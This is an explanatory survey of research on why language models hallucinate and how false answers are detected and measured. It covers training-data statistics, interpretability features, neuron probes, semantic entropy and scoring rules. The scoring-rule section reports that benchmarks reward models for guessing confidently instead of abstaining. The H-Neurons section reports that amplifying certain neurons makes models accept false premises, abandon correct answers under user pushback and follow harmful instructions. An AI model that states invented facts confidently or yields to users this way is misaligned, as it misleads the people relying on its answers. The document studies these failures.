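Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted link between the singleton rate and false statements. They started with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a list of six items from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They trained each model on 10,000 such lists, varying how often lists were repeated, and then had it generate 10,000 more. As the singleton rate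 rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated lists that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

This agrees with Kalai and Vempala's theorem, under which the error rate is at least about the singleton rate minus the model's miscalibration. If every fact is a singleton and only half the output is false, the model must be badly calibrated, and Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. The experiment reveals less about why the errors occur, because in a training set of fixed size, fewer singletons usually means fewer different facts, which leaves a bigram model with fewer actors, films and years to mix up. The exact numbers also shifted with the type of model and the data, so Miao and Kearns rely only on the direction of the effect.

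They then changed the calibration while keeping the singleton rate fixed. Giving extra weight to 312 of 5,000 training examples, about 6%, made the bigram models overconfident about those examples and in some cases halved the share of false lists. Such a model produces more of its output from facts it has learned well and less from uncertain ones, where true and false lists look alike. Giving extra weight to all the examples had no effect, because their relative frequencies stayed the same.

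In neural networks, the benefit of repetition depended on the model's design. Miao and Kearns trained two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2, all older models, on invented biographies, and again found fewer false statements at lower singleton rates. In T5-Small, at a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%. In both GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, and only repetition at the start reduced them, by 8–10%. Today's chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how repetition would affect them. T5-Small's accuracy on direct questions also stopped improving with the repetition, while a model trained without it continued to improve.

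Few publications appear only once in training data, so invented references need a different kind of test. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics, without letting it search. Of the 100 references, 15 were fully correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. For the papers that existed, Niimi scored how similar the generated reference was to the real one (1 is a perfect match) and compared the score with the paper's citation count on Google Scholar. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count (r = 0.75). On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in citations corresponds to an increase of about 0.2 in similarity.

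Niimi puts the middle of the transition from invention to recall at about 90 citations, and the start of nearly word-for-word recall at 1,248. The second number is the citation count of one paper in the sample, and some errors involved papers with far more citations. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year and venue for a paper with more than 12,000. It also credited "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" to researchers who had written two very famous papers with similar titles, but not that one. This looks like a blend of several well-known works, and repeating each of them more often in the training data might not prevent it.

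The model needed more repetition to get some parts of a reference right than others. Titles and first authors improved at lower citation counts, while co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong for less-cited papers and began to improve only at around 1,000 citations. Accuracy on the year was unrelated to citation count. Niimi suggests that the model guesses the year from when research on the topic was most active. A simpler explanation is that the prompt specified "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023. All four of the faulty references that Niimi examines in detail are dated 2023.

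A paper with several hundred citations should appear more than once in the training data, yet GPT-4.1 often got the details of such papers wrong. This fits the explanation that models have limited memory better than the explanation that they make errors on facts seen only once. But Niimi did not vary the model's training, and citation counts only approximate how often a reference appeared in it. The prompt also demanded five papers per topic with no explanation, which left the model little room to abstain, although it could leave uncertain fields blank.

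### Surnames, professions and other misleading clues

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, deliberately created misleading patterns. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city, and linked surnames to particular attributes, much as surnames ending in "-kov" go with Russian birthplaces. With probability ρ, the surname determined the attribute; otherwise, the attribute was chosen at random from all the possible values. With a hundred cities and a ρ of 0.9, someone who knew only a person's surname could name the right birth city about 90% of the time, while with a ρ of 0 they would do no better than chance.

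Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on half of these people and then taught them to answer "I don't know" about people who were not in the training data. As ρ rose, the models gave that answer less often when they should have, and they gave fewer correct answers about people who were in the training data. Methods for detecting false answers, such as checking how much probability the model gave to its own words, also worked less well. Models with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, did no better than models with a hundred million.

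At a high ρ, surname and birth city go together in the training data, and the same guess would usually be right about a new person who followed the rule. Wang and colleagues' term for these correlations, "spurious", is therefore a little misleading. The answers count as hallucinations because the strangers are not in the training data, so the correct response is "I don't know".

To look for the same effect in larger models, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models each question ten times. To measure how strongly a question and an answer were associated, they divided the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention at least one. When this score was high, the models expressed more confidence and gave more consistent answers. Wang and colleagues also tried several detection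 methods on the two smaller models, using the fifth of the questions with the highest scores, and most of the methods performed barely better than chance.

One of their examples is a question about which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered "Association for Computing Machinery". These are the association scores:

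| Words in the question | Association for Computing Machinery (wrong) | American Academy of Arts and Sciences (right) |
|---|---|---|
| "computer scientist" | 0.0785 | 0.0099 |
| "Sarita Vikram Adve" | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |

Out of every 10,000 articles that mention computer scientists or the Association, about 785 mention both. For the Academy the number is 99, so the profession is linked about eight times as strongly to the wrong answer. Adve's name doesn't correct this, even though it singles out one person. It appears in so few articles that both its scores are tiny, and its score with the Association is still three times its score with the Academy. A model can only get the answer right by recalling the fact about Adve, which Wang and colleagues think was very likely in its training data, since it is on Wikipedia.

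The table doesn't prove that these associations caused the error, because nobody retrained the model without them. The evidence for a causal effect comes from the experiment with invented surnames, in which Wang and colleagues changed only ρ.

### Frequent facts that crowd out rare ones

A model may also ignore the part of a question that makes it unusual. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one model named Kim Jong Un, as if the question had been about famous people there in general. Researchers call this knowledge overshadowing. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how to detect it by deleting a condition from the question, such as "singer", and checking whether the probabilities of the possible answers change. If they hardly change, the model was making little use of that condition.

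In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by training models from scratch on pairs of facts that share most of their wording. For example, "Happy New" is followed by "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" by "Day". They included one fact in each pair more often than the other, at ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. A model that predicted from "Happy" alone would complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" 67% of the time at a ratio of 2:1, and 99% of the time at 100:1.

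Real models do use the second word to some extent. To see how much, Zhang and colleagues counted how often a model gave the frequent answer to the rare question, and divided this by how often it gave that answer to the question it belonged to. The result, R, followed the formula

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

where P is the ratio of frequent to rare examples, and α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. Under this formula, going from 2:1 to 10:1 raises R by as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The formula can only hold over a limited range, because the logarithm grows without end, while a model can hardly give the frequent answer more often to the wrong question than to the right one. Within that range it was useful. Zhang and colleagues used it to predict the error rates of other models that they had trained further on ordinary sentences, and the predictions were off by 8% on average, relative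 to the actual rates.

R also rose when the distinctive words made up a smaller part of the sentence. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in which a living cat in a sealed box has an even chance of dying. They told GPT-4o that the cat was already dead when it went into the box and asked how likely it was to be alive. The model correctly answered 0%. When they described the box and its contents at greater length, but still said the cat was dead, the model answered 50%.

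Surprisingly, larger models made more of these errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently and so merge rare facts into similar, frequent ones. This result does not show that larger models make more errors overall, since R only concerns pairs of competing facts. It is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that size alone does not protect a model from misleading patterns.

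Zhang and colleagues also tried to make models give more weight to the neglected words. Their method, which requires no further training, computes the probabilities of the next token with and without those words, then favors the tokens that the words make more likely. On a test where the supplied text contradicts what the model learned in training, the method raised Llama-2-7B's share of exactly correct answers from 8.5% to 26.8%. On one of their own tests, Mistral-7B improved from 21.6% to 49.5%. The models must therefore have had some of the information they needed to answer correctly, though they were still wrong more than half the time.

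### A few words that trigger a false answer

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, traced false answers back to the words in the prompt that triggered them. Their program replaces random words in the prompt with similar ones and records how often the false answer still appears. It uses hundreds of these variants to build up the combination of words, not necessarily adjacent, that makes the false answer most likely.

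To test a trigger, Sun and colleagues put it into new prompts and filled the rest with other text, some of it random. When they kept half of the original prompt's tokens, Llama-70B gave the same false answer 46.5% of the time and Olmo-7B did so 42.5% of the time. The best existing methods for finding influential words reproduced the answer 19.8% and 27.5% of the time, respectively. Both models still repeated the false answer more than 20% of the time when random tokens made up three quarters of the prompt.

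In one case, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to summarize a paper and gave it only a link to arXiv, an online archive of research papers. GPT-4o instead described "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", a well-known paper from 2014. Pieces of the link, including the digits for the year and month, triggered this answer. When the researchers put a similar link after a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon, GPT-4o named the Adam paper again. It had no access to the linked paper, and a famous paper from the right year was a natural guess.

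Olmo's training data are public, so Sun and colleagues could look for the source of its triggers. For each trigger, they calculated what share of the documents containing it also contained the false answer. The higher this share was, the more reliably the trigger produced the false answer (r = 0.72). This is good evidence that the associations behind such errors come from the training data, but it doesn't show that every hallucination has a trigger. The false answer failed to return in more than half of the checks, and Sun and colleagues expect some errors to occur because nothing in the prompt is strongly associated with any answer, as with very rare facts.

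### New facts taught late in training

The example answers that developers use in post-training sometimes contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. Some researchers suspected that this teaches a model to state things it has no basis for. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea by fine-tuning PaLM 2-S, a Google model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

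To find out which facts were new to the model, the researchers asked each question in ten different prompts, each time recording the model's most probable answer and 16 random ones. If none of the answers was right, they counted the fact as unknown. Then they fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in those sets.

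The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had picked up few of the unknown facts, and leaving them out made almost no difference. After fifty passes it had learned everything in the data, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. The drop was larger when more of the facts were unknown. A simple equation fits the results well:

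accuracy (in %) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the fine-tuning data made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the data are unknown facts, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%. If it then learns the unknown half too, its score should fall to about 36.4%.

The damage is clearest when all the fine-tuning examples are of one kind. In this table, a fact is well known if the original model's most probable answer was always correct, and partly known if that answer was sometimes correct.

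| Facts used in fine-tuning | Accuracy on all test facts: at the peak | After 50 passes | Accuracy on well-known facts: at the peak | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Partly known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Fifty training passes through a set of unknown facts made the model fail on almost half of the questions it had previously answered most reliably. The same number of passes through known facts did little harm, so the length of training alone did not cause the failures. Developers can avoid most of the damage by stopping training early or removing unknown facts, but removing them requires testing what the model already knows.

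In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the total share of new facts matters less than how they are distributed. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the birth years, death years, majors and universities of invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about such people. In one version, every question of one type, such as majors, was about people new to the model. Its accuracy on that type of question then fell by more than half, even for people it had already learned about. It also did worse on the other types and on questions about real people and places.

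A few new facts did far more harm when the examples included no known facts of the same type. When Dang and colleagues replaced some of the known facts of one type with new ones and kept the rest, accuracy declined slowly at first. When they removed the rest, accuracy dropped sharply, even with few new facts. A company that fine-tunes a model on a short list of its own products might therefore do more damage than its length suggests, if the model knew none of the products before.

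Dang and colleagues substantially reduced the harm by adding a few known facts near the end of training. Miao and Kearns found that a similar method, late repetition, increased false statements in GPT-2. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Dang and colleagues asked direct questions about facts the model had already learned, whereas Miao and Kearns let their models write whole biographies freely. Nobody has shown that a single way of ordering the training data reduces both kinds of error.

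### Why guessing beats abstaining

Training data explain why a model lacks an answer or prefers the wrong one, but not why it answers instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues attribute this largely to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

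Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" might earn only 3 or 4 points out of 10 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with factual errors can earn 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose data, algorithms and finished models, so they may end up selecting models that guess.

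Some school exams discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. If the penalty is L, a guess earns p − L(1 − p) points on average. This is more than zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants answers only from those who are more than t sure can therefore set the penalty at L = t/(1 − t), which makes the average score for a guess

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

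The result is positive when p is above t and negative when it is below. Abstaining always scores zero.

| Required confidence t | Penalty L | Average score for a guess that is 60% likely to be right | Average score for one that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Penalizing errors is an old idea, and researchers have applied it to language models before, usually without stating the penalty in the question. Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model given the rule can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Without the rule, a low score may only mean that the model guessed more or less often than the examiner wanted.

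On SimpleQA with no stated scoring rule, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Ranking the models by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers counted and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, but GPT-5-mini's error rate rose to 76.7%. Because a short instruction caused this rise, much of the earlier gap in errors was probably due to GPT-5-mini abstaining more often rather than having more knowledge.

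### Stating the scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether scoring can discourage developers from adopting a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026 they ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a consistency check. In the check, a model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they do not.

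In each cell of the table below, the first number is without the check and the second is with it. The middle columns come from questions that stated no rule. The error rates are approximate because they are the published accuracies minus the published scores with a penalty of 1. In the last column, the questions stated a rule equivalent to that penalty.

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Score when the question states a penalty of 1 |
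|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For GPT-5, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered accuracy by seven percentage points. Most users would probably welcome that trade, but GPT-5 would drop in an accuracy ranking. The check would also lower the accuracy of the other three models. When the questions stated the penalty, all four models scored higher with the check than without it.

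The check also slightly improved the scores when the question stated that there was no penalty. GPT-5, for example, went from 0.50 to 0.51. This comparison is less convincing than the others because the check worked differently. When its two answers disagreed, the model picked the better one instead of abstaining, which this scoring rule never rewards.

The published scores also suggest that applying the penalty does more than announcing it to make the check attractive. When Kalai and colleagues applied a penalty of 1 without mentioning it in the question, the check still raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28, and the other three models improved too. Announcing the penalty made the models more careful even without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

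The models still answered many questions on which they were less likely to be right than the rule required. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalize a method that reduces errors. It doesn't show how often developers have rejected such methods for that reason, or how much less today's models would hallucinate if the main tests had always penalized errors. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model with these penalties. A more direct approach is to change the rewards used in training, and Wang and colleagues cite *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) as an example. A model trained this way would still need reasonable estimates of how likely it is to be right, which is difficult when misleading patterns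 make wrong answers look certain.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. The harm from an error also varies. Inventing the meaning of an acronym is usually harmless, but overstating how much weight an elevator can carry can be dangerous. The model therefore has to infer from the question how much confidence an answer requires.

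## What researchers find inside a model when it makes something up

Saying that a hallucinating model "perceives" patterns that do not exist makes a claim about what happens inside it. Researchers can partly check this, because they can record the numbers a model computes and change them while it runs. Interpreting the numbers is harder, because nobody designed the methods a model learns in training. Anthropic says in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its models do most of what they do.

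### Features, probes and interventions

At every token, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the same neuron may respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a sum of features:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a feature's direction (a fixed list of the same length), each a is that feature's strength at this token, and b is a constant. Training penalizes both inaccuracy and the number of active features, so only a few are active at once. Researchers then name each feature after the texts that activate it, such as mentions of Texas.

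A probe is a simpler tool. Researchers collect a model's activations from, for example, right and wrong answers, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier works on new examples, the activations carry information about correctness, although the model may not use it.

To test whether a feature affects the output, researchers add a multiple of its direction to the activations or subtract one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they suppressed its Texas features and activated its California features, it answered "Sacramento".

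### Abstaining by default

Lindsey and colleagues also studied what the model does with a name it does not know. When they had it continue the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When they asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of him. They traced the apology through these steps:

1. Features that are active in almost any chat activate a group of "can't answer" features, so abstention is the default.
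2. The name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. The word "sport" activates features that favor naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

If the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

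The same mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Some of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, the model abstained. Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features and watched the answers:

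| Question | Normal response | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Abstains | Activate "known answer" and "known entity" | Names a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes gives words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Activate "unfamiliar name" | Does not abstain |
| A paper by Batson | Abstains | Activate "known answer" | Invents an answer |
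| A paper by Karpathy | Names a paper by others | Suppress "known answer" and "known entity" | Abstains, if the suppression is strong enough |

Four of the five results fit the explanation, but the third does not, because an unfamiliar name should have led the model to abstain. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggests to Lindsey and colleagues that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. The model's attention patterns control how information moves between tokens. The method treats these patterns as fixed, so it cannot trace causes that work by changing them.

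### Features for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in two of Google's open Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they left out the rest. They then looked for features that were active on a large share of one group and a small share of the other.

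The best of these features worked for all four types of entity and lay in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the "unknown" features were active on these titles more often than the "known" features were.

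When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, it abstained on almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced abstention only slightly. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that a signal of unfamiliarity causes abstention than that a false signal of familiarity causes invention. In Claude, the evidence was stronger for the second claim, which may reflect differences between the models or the methods.

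The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. Certain parts of the model, called attention heads, fetch facts about an entity from the place in the text where its name appears. Strengthening the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the entity was well known. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were strong, as in the Claude study. They were about twice the overall size of the activations they altered, but random features of the same strength served as a control.

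Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, but they also affected whether the chat model abstained from answering. Post-training had apparently connected abstention to a distinction the model learned in pretraining. The connection was unreliable, however. When asked "Are you sure you know" a certain player or film, the model leaned towards "Yes" even for ones it didn't know.

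### Why some questions draw an invented answer

A familiar name cannot be the whole explanation, because models also answer questions about things that researchers have made up. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, wrote 200 such questions for each of 15 relations. The models' answers included a US location for the nonexistent Tedoso Hall and the constellation Scorpius for the invented star Bolo-03459. Lu and colleagues suspected that models invent more when the relation is very regular.

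They measured regularity on real pairs, such as landmarks and their countries. For each relation they fitted one formula, ô = Ws + b, which predicts the activations for the country (o) from those for the landmark (s). They then checked, on pairs left out of the fitting, how much closer the prediction ô came to o than s had been:

Δcos = cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For example, Lu and colleagues report a score of 0.94 for the countries of landmarks and 0.62 for the chief executives of companies. In all four models, the relations with higher scores, out of 15, tended to have a higher share of invented answers (r between 0.58 and 0.84). The correlation also held in a model with 123 billion parameters (r = 0.58).

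A formula that works for every real landmark also gives a result for Tedoso Hall, and that result probably lies close to some country. The model can therefore give a plausible answer without any information about the place. For real entities, the same regularity was associated with more accurate answers, so removing it would presumably reduce accuracy.

Lu and colleagues did not intervene on the models, and present the result as a correlation. Very regular relations may also have fewer possible answers, which makes guessing easier. Their controls suggest this is not the whole explanation, but they could not fully separate the effect of regularity from that of easier guessing.

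### Neurons associated with hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched individual neurons for signs of hallucination. They asked six open models trivia questions, ten times each. For each model they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without abstaining. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer, then trained a probe to pick out the wrong answers from these measurements. The training penalized the use of many neurons, so the probe kept fewer than one in a thousand.

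On new trivia questions, the six probes classified 70–84% of answers correctly, compared with 56–68% for probes built on the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions, they classified 66–76% correctly. On questions about invented things, five of them reached 72–97%, but the probe for Llama-3.1-8B classified only 43% correctly, worse than the probe built on random neurons. The probes also worked on the base versions of the models, so these neurons were already linked to false answers before post-training.

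When Gao and colleagues amplified the neurons, the models generally became more compliant. They more often accepted false premises (such as that cats have feathers), gave up correct answers when a user objected, and followed harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that inventing an answer is one form of it. Compliance rose unevenly, though, and in some models it fell at intermediate or high levels of amplification.

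In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, reported a replication on Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious to the probe than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. For Gemma, the scores were:

| Probe trained on | Tested on trivia | Tested on biomedical questions | Tested on web search questions |
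|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Biomedical questions | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Web search questions | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The biomedical probe was nearly perfect on its own subject but poor on the other two sets. There it still ranked wrong answers above right ones somewhat more often than chance, but its yes-or-no classifications were no more accurate than guessing. Using it on a new topic would require setting a new threshold with answers already known to be right or wrong.

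The replication gives little support to the idea that particular neurons are responsible for hallucination. No neuron appeared in the probes for all three subjects. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the probe left out, so another set might have done equally well. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled data, they often got different neurons.

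If these neurons caused false answers, switching them off should make a model more accurate. Instead, Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers left it at 48.2%. MedGemma's accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. Cavus and colleagues take these small but statistically significant drops as evidence of a causal effect. But they did not test whether the intervention damaged the models' general abilities. Their method also counts abstentions as wrong, so accuracy may have fallen because the models abstained more often.

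### Truth probes

A truth probe is trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, or true statements from false ones. Gao and colleagues' probes are one example. Ferrando and colleagues found that even a single feature can help tell right answers from wrong ones. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, one feature, measured just before the answer began, predicted whether the answer would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation."

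So some information about a coming error exists before the model writes its answer. The model may answer anyway, because its training doesn't guarantee that this information affects whether it abstains. A score of 0.73 also means that, given one wrong and one right answer chosen at random, the feature would rank them in the wrong order about 27% of the time.

### Semantic entropy

Another method requires no access to a model's activations. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. For instance, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model may sometimes give the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

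A second model first sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. In the simplest version of the method, p is the share of answers in a group, and

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where Σ means adding up over all groups. Suppose a model gives six answers of G12C and four of G12D. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. Here are some other imaginary cases:

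| Ten answers | Size of the groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten wordings of "Paris" | 10 | 0 |
| KRAS G12C six times, G12D four times | 6 and 4 | 0.67 |
| Ten different birthdays | 1 each | 2.30 |
| The same false answer ten times | 10 | 0 |

Without the sorting step, ten wordings of "Paris" would score 2.30, as high as ten different birthdays. But the sorting can also cause false alarms, as it did when a model gave the launch date of a television service once as "1998" and twice as "1 October 1998", and the method treated these as different meanings. Li and Du add that the groups can depend on the order in which the software compares the answers. Their version lets an answer belong partly to several groups, and they report steadier estimates when there are only a few answers.

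Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, including trivia, biomedicine and arithmetic word problems. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a truth probe, and it scored between 0.78 and 0.81 in each of three model families. The probe did worse when it was trained on a different question set from the one it was tested on, whereas semantic entropy needs no training examples. For longer texts, the researchers had software split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, turn each claim into questions, and ask each question several times.

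The last row of the table shows the method's main weakness. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time, and its semantic entropy will then be zero.

### Errors that survive rewording

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) retested 14 methods for detecting or correcting false answers, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. It first checked whether changing the wording, instructions or sampling settings could produce the right answer. Ten rewordings per question produced the right answer for 62% of the questions that the models had originally got wrong. People make similar mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's.

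The 62% probably includes some lucky guesses, because a single right answer was enough for a question to count. For the typical question in this group, only 17% of rewordings led to the right answer with Gemma and 13% with Llama. Still, the result suggests that models often give a false answer when they could have given the true one.

Another 36% of the errors survived every change. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", this share fell to 4%, because the models now expressed uncertainty about most of these questions. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the persistent errors that remained, compared with about a third before. Among these detectors, those that read internal activations did best on persistent errors. (Kim and colleagues call such errors "confabulations", almost the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by the word.)

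This complicates detection in general, because as models get better at admitting uncertainty, they state a larger share of their remaining errors with confidence, and comparing answers is least likely to catch those errors. However, the seven detectors varied widely, and Kim and colleagues tested only two fairly small models.

### Is false recognition faulty pattern perception?

In the Karpathy example, the features for familiar names responded correctly, since Karpathy's name is familiar from the training data. The mistake was treating that familiarity as a sign that the model could name one of his papers. Familiar names and answerable questions usually go together, but they didn't here. The Tedoso Hall example also involves a real pattern, since landmarks are located in countries. Apart from the objection that models have no senses, "faulty pattern perception" is a fair description of both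 mistakes if it means applying a real pattern too widely.

False recognition also explains only why the model answered, not why it gave that particular answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model chose the ImageNet paper because Karpathy is known for deep learning and the paper is famous in that field. The training experiments with surnames and professions are better evidence of how such associations produce a particular wrong answer.

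Many other hallucinations need a different explanation. The model that continued the plain text about Batkin with "Pickleball" did so because a sport was the likely next word and there was no chat to trigger its default of abstaining, not because it had mistaken him for someone familiar. A model that repeats a popular misconception may recognize the subject correctly and reproduce a false claim from its training data. A model that miscounts the letters in a familiar word has trouble with spelling, whatever else it knows about the word. If a model answers correctly when the question is reworded, its original error was not due to a missing fact.

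None of these studies measured how many everyday hallucinations come from false recognition. Lindsey and colleagues traced one natural example in detail, in a model that is now two years old, and the other studies also used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may rely on the same mechanism, but researchers would have to trace those models to establish that.

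## How often current models hallucinate, and what the tests measure

Testers count false answers in different ways, so one may report a hallucination rate of 37% and another a rate of 86% from the same set of answers.

### Several rates from the same answers

Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. Model A gets 57 right, gets 37 wrong, and declines to answer 6. Model B gets 50 right, gets 3 wrong, and declines to answer 47.

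| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 37/100 = 37% | 3/100 = 3% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 37/94 = 39% | 3/53 = 6% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 37/43 = 86% | 3/50 = 6% |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 20 | 47 |

The second row is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to trust an answer. The third row shows how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining.

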